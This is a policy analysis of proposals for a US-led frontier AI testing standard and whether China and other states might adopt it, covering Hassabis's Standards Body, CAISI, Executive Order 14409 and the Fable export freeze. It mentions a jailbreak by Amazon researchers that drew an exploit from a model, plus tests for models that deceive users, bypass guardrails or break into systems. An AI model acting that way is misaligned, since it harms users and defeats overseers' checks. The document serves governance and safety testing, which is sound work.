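# Could an American-led AI testing standard win adoption from China and other states?

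## What is being proposed, and what would it mean for other states to adopt it?

In the summer of 2026 the chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading AI developers, each published a plan for outside oversight of the most capable AI models. All three plans would have the United States lead. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave the most concrete account of a testing body. On 14 July he proposed an American organisation that would test such models before release, and he hoped its work would become the starting point for international standards. The organisation remains a proposal, and it is unclear whether China or any other state would accept it.

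Suppose a lab in Hangzhou or Paris has trained a new model and plans to release it next month. An American body asks for access to test whether the model could help someone break into a power company's network or grow a dangerous virus. The lab has to decide whether to agree, and its government has to decide whether to allow the test and whether to believe the result. If the model fails, the American government can keep it off the American market, but it would need other governments' help to keep it off the market elsewhere.

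### Tests, assessments and approvals

A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time, so a model that qualifies this year may not next year. A regulator can define the category by the amount of arithmetic used in training. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, a detailed legal design for the kind of body Hassabis wants, would start with models trained with 10^26 or more floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet. The alternative is to measure what a model can do. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), a white paper published three weeks before Hassabis's essay, accepts the arithmetic count as a stopgap but argues that it is both too broad and too narrow. Google would replace it with a measure of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or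 give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tools.

A dangerous-capability test tries to measure directly whether a model can do harm. For hacking, testers might give the model a copy of a computer network, cut off from the internet, and count how often it breaks in. For biology, they might ask it to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure and compare its answers with those of trained specialists. They may run the same test with the model's refusals and filters switched on and then off, to distinguish a model that can do harm but refuses from one that can't.

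A pass mark is harder to set for an AI model than for, say, a car's brakes. A model that is good at finding software flaws is more useful to network defenders but also more dangerous if attackers use it. Somebody has to decide how much of this skill is acceptable, or how good the safeguards must be to make up for it.

The standard is the agreed test, meaning the tasks, the procedure for running them and the pass mark. An assessment applies that test to a particular model. An approval is permission to sell the model, which normally comes from a state. Governments can have a standard and an assessment without an approval. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes one such effort, Appia, which is meant to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, so that institutions in different countries can trust each other's work. OpenAI's June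 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, also separates assessment from approval. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing office, would evaluate the most capable models and recommend fixes, but its role is "not to approve or block deployments" (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). A foreign government could tolerate a good deal of American assessment on those terms and still object strongly to an American approval.

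### Hassabis's proposal, step by step

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* is a short personal essay without the detail of a bill. He argues for acting now because a commercial and geopolitical race has pushed AI capabilities ahead of anyone's understanding of them. He thinks the United States is well placed to take the first step, given its economic and technical standing. He also had an example of how not to do it. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in the interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

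The Standards Body would first choose a set of benchmarks, which are fixed tests with numerical scores, and set a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Models below the thresholds, such as those of most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would update the benchmarks as models improved. Hassabis would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, keep their networks secure, vet key staff and fund safety research properly. He expects labs to want the label, telling Axios, "I think that's a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have."

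These benchmarks only determine which models need a safety review. The review would be voluntary at first, and labs would share a model with the body "up to 30 days before release". Thirty days is the maximum, so a lab that shared its model a week before launch would still comply. The examiners, working with federal agencies and the US National Labs (government research laboratories, some of which design nuclear weapons), would test for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. They would also look for signs that a model deceives its users or tries to bypass its own safety guardrails.

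Hassabis also wants the review to cover design choices that have little to do with dangerous capabilities. It would check that developers put digital watermarks on AI-generated images and that models produce their reasoning in text a human can read. A foreign lab that submitted to the full review would therefore be accepting American views on how to design a model as well as American limits on dangerous capabilities.

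The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter at first. The Frontier Labs would help write the early ones, and the body would later build up the staff to write "held-out" tests, which the labs never see in advance. These measures are meant to prevent overfitting, since a developer who knows the questions can, deliberately or not, train a model to do well on them without making it any safer.

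Once the procedure has proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before anyone could deploy them in the US market. This is a market-access condition, a rule that a product must pass a test before it can be sold in a country. Hassabis writes that this requirement "could quickly follow", but he gives no date and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough. After release, labs would keep working with the body to fix critical vulnerabilities. If the danger grew, the arrangement could become stricter, up to a coordinated slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

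Two statements in Hassabis's essay matter most for other countries. He writes that the framework could apply to frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". (Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and sells access.) He also calls the American effort "a strong starting point for creating shared international standards", and adds that ideally it would spur the international community towards a consensus on the most serious risks.

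### The comparison with FINRA

Hassabis bases his model on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers, who fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. According to Thomas, such a body works because firms have to be members, the industry funds it, and the supervising agency can direct or veto what it does. Its rules have the force of law for members, and a firm that loses a case can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

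The attraction for AI is mostly speed and pay. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Hassabis wants substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire first-rate staff and buy the computing power for large-scale tests. His essay calls for a board that includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives. He told Axios that most of the board would be independent, and that it would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as people from industry, government and the open-source world.

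The idea reached the White House quickly. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for such a body under the SEC, and the president's chief of staff was reviewing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that a FINRA-inspired body could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, and adds that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part".

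The comparison with FINRA is less encouraging for international adoption. FINRA's authority comes from American statute, covers people who do business in American markets, and does not depend on foreign regulators copying its rules. The compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would need a similar legal basis. Thomas thinks that stage requires legislation, though he sees ways for the president to start a voluntary version without Congress. He says foreign firms would have to comply without votes or board seats, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances that sensitive cyber and biological testing requires, and partly because Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on rules for the American market. He considers this normal, since foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they did not help write. His account fairly describes how one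 country regulates its own market, but it explains much less well how an international standard comes about, because a government that adopts a standard usually expects some say in it.

### What the essay leaves open for foreign labs and governments

Hassabis doesn't say what "sharing" a model involves. A lab might have to hand over the model's parameters, which are its most valuable secret, or it might only have to let examiners send questions to a model on its own servers. That difference could decide whether a Chinese lab agrees to testing that involves US National Labs. He also doesn't say who would see the results, or whether American agencies could use a weakness that the examiners found.

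Before release, only the developer knows how a model scores, so the body would also depend on labs to report when their models reach the threshold. In the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, Hassabis describes a similar practice at Google DeepMind, which talks to governments and AI security institutes as its new models reach certain scores. A foreign lab without those relationships has no obvious reason to volunteer the same information, apart from the prestige he mentions.

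The essay has even less detail on foreign governments, and it doesn't mention China by name. Hassabis briefed European officials before he published, according to Axios, but he doesn't reserve a seat for a foreign state or lab in either the essay or his interview. He doesn't say whether a test by Britain's or China's own institute could replace the American one, or how American tests would become "shared international standards". He hopes the world will reach consensus but proposes no procedure for reaching it. He may have left this out deliberately, since the first task was to persuade Washington.

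Google's white paper proposes a mechanism for international adoption, where the essay expresses only a hope. Its testing body, a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO), would sit at the centre of reciprocity agreements, "such that models verified by the FARO would be automatically verified in reciprocal jurisdictions". Thomas reads this as a system in which each country tests its own firms' models and recognises the others' approvals. Google's sentence covers only the recognition of American approvals abroad, and the next sentence describes the American body as setting "the global benchmark". Chinese or French officials would want to know whether their own countries' approvals would count in the United States.

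### The plans of Altman, Amodei and OpenAI

In a *Financial Times* article of 1 July, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others. It would set accepted standards, give impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and reward compliance with access by making the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". One of his models is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which polices civilian nuclear energy and did so even while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. SiliconANGLE notes a weakness in the comparison, which is that inspectors can walk through an enrichment plant but outsiders can barely see into the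 data centres where developers train their models.

It is unclear whether China would belong to Altman's forum. In May, The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI supported a US-led global body with China as a member. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reported that Altman raised his forum with heads of government at the G7 summit in France a month later, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane afterwards described it to reporters as a space for "the different democratic countries". Those are two different institutions, and the July wording about nations that follow the rules could fit either. There was also some doubt about how much the forum would bind anyone. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the executives'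 offer only if they and civil society helped write the standards and the results were enforceable.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposes the strongest domestic powers. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, bases its plan on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. Models above a threshold of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

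Abroad, Amodei would build a coalition of democracies with compatible testing rules. Members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. Other countries could join later if they were willing to meet the coalition's standards, and he would make staying outside steadily less attractive. He hopes the whole world will eventually join. But in the same passage he calls for tighter controls on chip exports to China and describes the coalition as a way to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, so Beijing would encounter the testing standard as part of a package aimed largely at China.

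OpenAI made a milder proposal in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called on 9 September for compulsory national safety rules in the United States and argued that the country needs credible standards at home if it is to lead abroad. Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called on Washington to lead an effort on global technical standards, especially for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would do the research that produces their own successors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the standards could cover the measurement of capabilities, human oversight of automated research, and common severity levels for incident reports. They would not amount to licensing, compulsory pre-release review or approval. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα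 ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains that each government would decide whether and how to put them into its own law. InfoCom lists the AI institutes that OpenAI wants to build on as those of Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom, but not China. OpenAI's case for American leadership is partly strategic. In passages quoted in Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, the company argues that leading now will decide whether AI strengthens the networks that the United States and its allies already have.

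| Plan | Who sets the tests | Who can stop a release | Who is bound | Role for foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | The Standards Body, at first with the labs' help | The Standards Body, for the US market, once a pass is compulsory | Developers of frontier models for the US market, whatever their origin | They may submit models; no stated role in governing the body |
| Altman's forum | Governments and experts under US leadership | Unclear; the forum's lever is access to the technology | Nations and companies that take part | Members, with China's place uncertain |
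| Amodei | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | The US government | Developers of models above a computing threshold | Democracies coordinate their rules; others may join on the coalition's terms |
| OpenAI, September | National AI institutes, with the United States leading | Nobody, unless a government gives itself the power | Nobody, until a government adopts the standards | Partners in writing them |

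Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* stresses how much the three executives agree on, and says their main dispute is whether government should be the sole final referee. Hassabis told the Los Angeles Times that his plan was "very compatible" with the other two. That seems right for domestic testing, since an American body could run much the same hacking test under any of them. But the plans differ in the role they give foreign governments, as the table's last column shows. A foreign government would be a bystander under Hassabis's text, a junior partner or an adversary under Amodei's, and something like a co-author under OpenAI's September plan. OpenAI's plan also has the lightest requirements of the three.

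### Four levels of adoption

"Adoption" can therefore mean several things, and a prediction about one of them says little about the rest. Four levels cover the range.

The lowest level of adoption is *submission*, in which a foreign lab gives its model to the American body for testing. The lab decides whether to submit, though its government may forbid it. A market-access condition could get labs to submit without any foreign government's agreement, and the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan would work this way. But submission may cover only the models sold in the United States. Thomas speaks of certifying the "U.S. version" of a foreign model, and a lab could have that version tested and sell a different one everywhere else.

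*Acceptance* means that a foreign government treats an American test result as good enough for its own purposes and does not repeat the test. Google's reciprocity agreements are an example. When each side accepts the other's results, the arrangement is called mutual recognition, which is easier to justify at home than one-way acceptance. Acceptance requires few staff and little computing power, but the government must trust an American body funded by American companies to report honestly on American models.

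At the level of *incorporation*, a foreign government writes the same tests into its own rules and runs them itself. OpenAI's September plan aims for this. The government keeps its own examiners and the power to refuse approval, so it doesn't have to trust American verdicts as much. Hassabis's design makes this difficult because its held-out tests work only while they stay secret, and a government can't copy a test it hasn't seen. Either the Americans share the questions and risk a leak to that country's labs, or the other state writes its own questions to the same specification, in which case both sides need a way to check that the two versions are equally hard.

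The highest level is *shared control*, in which several states jointly decide what the tests and pass marks are and when to change them. Altman's forum comes closest, though "US-led" leaves open how much control Washington would share. This level matters more for AI than for a technology that changes more slowly, because whoever writes the revisions holds the real power. If the tests change every quarter, a state that has incorporated them must either follow each American revision or let its own rules diverge from the original.

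A country does not have to go through the levels in order. China could refuse to let its labs submit anything to an American body and still negotiate over a jointly controlled standard, or it could press for one through WAICO, the AI organisation it launched in Shanghai in July 2026. A small state with no frontier lab has nothing to submit, but it might accept American results immediately because it cannot test models itself.

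## What testing does the US government do now, and how firm is it?

Until Hassabis's Standards Body exists, other states can accept or copy only the testing that US agencies already do. CAISI examines models under agreements with their developers. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, has been responsible for deciding which models hack well enough to need a government review. Neither arrangement gives the government power to stop a release. But in June the Commerce Department forced two models off the market with an export-control letter, which was not part of either arrangement.

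### CAISI and its agreements with the labs

The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". The work changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI still tests how much frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

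The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, as MeriTalk reports. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, so the agreements cover all five labs that Tom's Hardware counts as the major American ones. NIST renegotiated the older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI may test models before and after release. Developers may also give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

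The Commerce Department reports more than 40 completed assessments, some of them on unreleased models. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how long each assessment took or whether any of them changed a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency. The Council on Foreign Relations says companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

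CAISI also depends heavily on the administration in office. Its current director, Chris Fall, took over in spring 2026 after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days. White House officials reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

In May 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the office had no permanent legal standing and that Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. Lawmakers have since had several broader proposals before them. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft on security testing. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan draft from June that would create a federal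 framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. Congress was still considering the FRONTIER Act on 26 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That bill would cover companies' internal risk management and governance, as well as third-party evaluation.

State legislatures have moved faster than the federal government and now have more binding rules on frontier models. The law firm Crowell & Moring points to state laws that require transparency plans and incident reports, to safety audits in Illinois, and to a new California process for validating AI auditors.

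### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump created the US testing framework with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, which covers testing, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days to do two things.

The agencies first had to develop a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models reach that level, after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The order doesn't specify the level or define the term any further. It concerns only hacking, so it would not cover a model that was mediocre at breaking into networks but very good at designing biological viruses. CAISI would still examine such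 a model under its own agreements, and Hassabis's body would test for both dangers.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the model goes to those partners, and the public may wait longer. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The signed version also added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. NIST, which is CAISI's parent agency, therefore has an advisory role in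 the framework, and the NSA has the decisive one.

The NSA is a surprising choice to test models for an international standard. In a memorandum signed three days later, Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The agencies that test a model's hacking ability are therefore also likely customers for it.

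Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause doesn't forbid a department to impose one under another law, and section 5 preserves whatever authority departments already have. The order also doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. Its benchmark determines which models should be reviewed, but the review has no pass mark and doesn't end in an approval.

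The Congressional Research Service also warns that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the problem. The order relies on existing budgets. It would also put sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, making those systems attractive to spies.

### The framework that nobody outside has read

On 3 August the White House announced that its voluntary AI testing framework was ready. An official said the agencies had met their deadline and talks on the next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not release the framework's text, its metrics or the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

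Two months later, the government had still not published a definition of a covered model or criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The federation, a policy research group, objects more to the concentration of authority than to the secrecy. The NSA both sets the threshold and judges which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, because they don't depend on the developers' money and already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Under this proposal, NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, and the security agencies would keep the final decision.

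### How the government took Fable and Mythos off the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of vetted organisations for defensive security work. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI (Britain's testing institute), private testers and Anthropic's own staff tried to break Fable's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours on this in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks.

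At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American customers.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable in a particular way to get it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same problems to other models, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an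 obvious interest in that result, but the letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders have mostly had to rely on the company's account. If that account is right, the order withdrew an ability that foreigners could still get from a Chinese model.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies got the model back, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the department removed the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

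By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that their department had treated as inadequate.

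Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Lutnick's letter of 30 June also recorded Anthropic's agreement to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for later models. In its own post, the company promised to give officials early access to its safeguards as well as its models, assign staff to work with government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. These commitments go well beyond what developers are asked to do under the June order.

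The legal basis for the letter was new. The department relied on its power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its parameters or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it the power to control remote use, which suggests that some legislators think it doesn't have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

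### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the same day as the partial exemption for Mythos. It had already shown officials its plans and the models' capabilities. At their request, it began the release with a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. The administration approved access one customer at a time, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by The Next Web (2026). OpenAI accepted the process but wrote that it should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

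The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have sent OpenAI a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and after the events of the previous two weeks it had little need to. The agencies had until the start of August to finish the framework, so in June officials were helping to choose trusted partners before anyone had settled the procedure for choosing them.

### Is this licensing under another name?

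Even before the export-control letter, lawyers doubted that the review would stay optional. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to its secret benchmark and government-managed review window. TechTarget questioned whether a company that sells to federal agencies, or hopes to, could really refuse.

The events of June made the critics' case much stronger. Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreign users. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote in a post that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*). Some of the criticism came from people close to the president. When a strong new Chinese model appeared in July, his former AI adviser David Sacks spoke of America "tying itself in knots" and blamed, among other things, the push for government approval of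 models.

The administration can argue that its June action was an emergency measure against a particular danger and had little to do with the general rules for releasing models. Its order disclaims licensing, and officials sent the letter because they feared that hostile users would strip away Fable's safeguards. They withdrew the controls once they were satisfied that Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Mayer Brown gives this argument some support, accepting that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis and offering a narrower reading of the letter, in which the department was targeting dangerous outputs rather than claiming authority over every AI model.

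The administration is right that it has no general licensing system. A lab can release a model without asking the government. But the developers of the strongest models now know that officials can withdraw a product after launch, so they will sensibly ask first. Asking gets them less than a licence would, because a licence would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Fable had been through government testing before its release, and officials still withdrew it three days later.

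Anthropic objected to the procedure. It believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A foreign government would want much the same before relying on an American test result, because a favourable result does not currently stop another part of the US government from going against it the following week.

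### From a planned regulator to a one-page accord

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's plan for a body modelled on FINRA was partly an attempt to end this improvisation. It was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies that found the administration inconsistent, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal. The plan would have given both industries a larger part in setting safety standards. As of mid-July, Trump had not yet reviewed it, and it was unclear which tests the body would run, who would pay for it or how the Securities and Exchange Commission would supervise AI companies. A White House official said only that the administration was weighing several proposals.

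The administration chose a much lighter approach on 29 September, when Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence".) The Accord set up no regulator but did not rule one out, since the signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law.

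Under the Accord, each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, both for dangerous abilities and for any tendency to break into systems without authorization. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The Accord created no new legal duties, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* observes. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

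CAISI measures what a model can do, whereas the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working, so a company could pass the audit with a very dangerous model if it guarded the model well. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the Accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but were not among CAISI's five labs in May. The Accord's signatories also plan to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could cause antitrust trouble. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

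On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump gave them the aim of keeping America in the lead. Crowell & Moring's summary of the announcement includes no instruction to test models or write a standard.

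The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies again. According to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their outside auditors and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. The standards are also internal to each company, so a foreign government could face six different sets.

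### Could another government copy it?

If Brazil or Indonesia wanted to write the American tests into its own rules, it could easily copy the outline of the June order. But it would have to devise its own hacking tasks and threshold, because the US keeps both secret, and decide without guidance who should get early access. Accepting American results would take less work, but the order provides for sharing assessments only with AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate", not with foreign governments. Developers can also decline to take part, in which case there would be no results for their models.

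There are good reasons for some of this. Publishing a hacking test would allow the overfitting that Hassabis wants held-out tests to prevent, and could show attackers what the examiners look for. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that models soon reach the top of existing benchmarks, and that a certificate issued at one moment is little guide to a system that keeps changing. A flexible arrangement can respond quickly. In June, for example, Anthropic built a new safeguard and CAISI tested it in under three weeks. Congress has spent much longer on its bills. If it had put the May draft's 90-day review into law, it would have needed to pass another act to shorten the period to 30 days.

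These reasons justify secret questions that change often, but not leaving developers to guess who may receive a model early, what evidence can get one withdrawn, or how to contest a decision. Rules on these matters can stay fixed for years while the questions change every few months, and publishing the rules gives an attacker very little help. The Federation of American Scientists' plan takes roughly this approach, with a classified benchmark and public criteria for trusted partners.

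After the Fable episode, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which other countries could also use. The proposed scale has four scores: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. Had the scale existed then, officials who disagreed would at least have had to say which score they disputed. The scale is still a draft by companies whose own products would be graded on it, and Washington hasn't adopted it. But a foreign institute could apply it to a jailbreak it found itself, without access to the NSA's benchmark.

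## Why would a foreign lab submit its models for American approval?

The large American labs cooperate with government testers partly because the Commerce Department could cut off their models, as it did with Fable and Mythos. A Chinese lab that runs its own model on servers in Asia has much less to fear from an export-control letter, so Hassabis has to offer it another reason to cooperate.

Hassabis's essay offers one material reason, access to the American market once a pass becomes compulsory, and a softer one, the prestige of being a designated Frontier Lab. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* describes market access as the only motivation he gives and says it is unclear why foreign companies would submit. The article overlooks prestige, though prestige would probably matter little to a lab's finance director.

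### A rule for the lab's decision

A small calculation makes the lab's choice easier to follow. It is purely an illustration, with made-up numbers, and comes from neither Hassabis nor any lab. It has four terms:

- V is the yearly profit the lab would make in the United States with approval.
- L is the share of V that it would keep without approval.
- q is the chance that its models pass.
- C is the total yearly cost of submitting, which includes delay, exposing the models to a rival government, and displeasure at home.

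A lab that stays away earns LV. A lab that submits earns V if it passes and LV if it fails, and it pays C either way, so on average it earns qV + (1 − q)LV − C. Submitting is the better choice when

q(1 − L)V > C.

Suppose a lab would earn an American profit of 100 with approval (V), has a 70% chance of being approved (q), and submitting costs it 30 (C). If it would keep only a tenth of that profit without approval (L = 0.1), the expected gain from submitting is 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63, which exceeds the cost, so the lab submits. If it would keep 60% (L = 0.6), the expected gain is 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28, so it does not submit. With these numbers, submitting is worthwhile only when L is below about 0.57.

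The rule assumes that a failed model keeps the same share L as a model the lab never submitted. This may overstate the gain from submitting, because customers might drop a model after hearing that it failed. If a failure cost the lab all its American sales, the gain would fall only from 63 to 60 in the first case, but from 28 to 10 in the second. Fear of failing in public is therefore a stronger deterrent for labs that could do well in America without approval.

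### What the American market is worth to Chinese labs

China has the strongest labs outside the United States, and one of them, MiniMax, earns most of its money abroad. The Shanghai company sells a video generator and chat apps, and it sells programmers access to its models. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 73% of its revenue that year, or $57.7 million, came from outside mainland China. The share fell to 60.8% in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Foreign sales more than tripled from a year earlier, but sales in mainland China grew more than fivefold.

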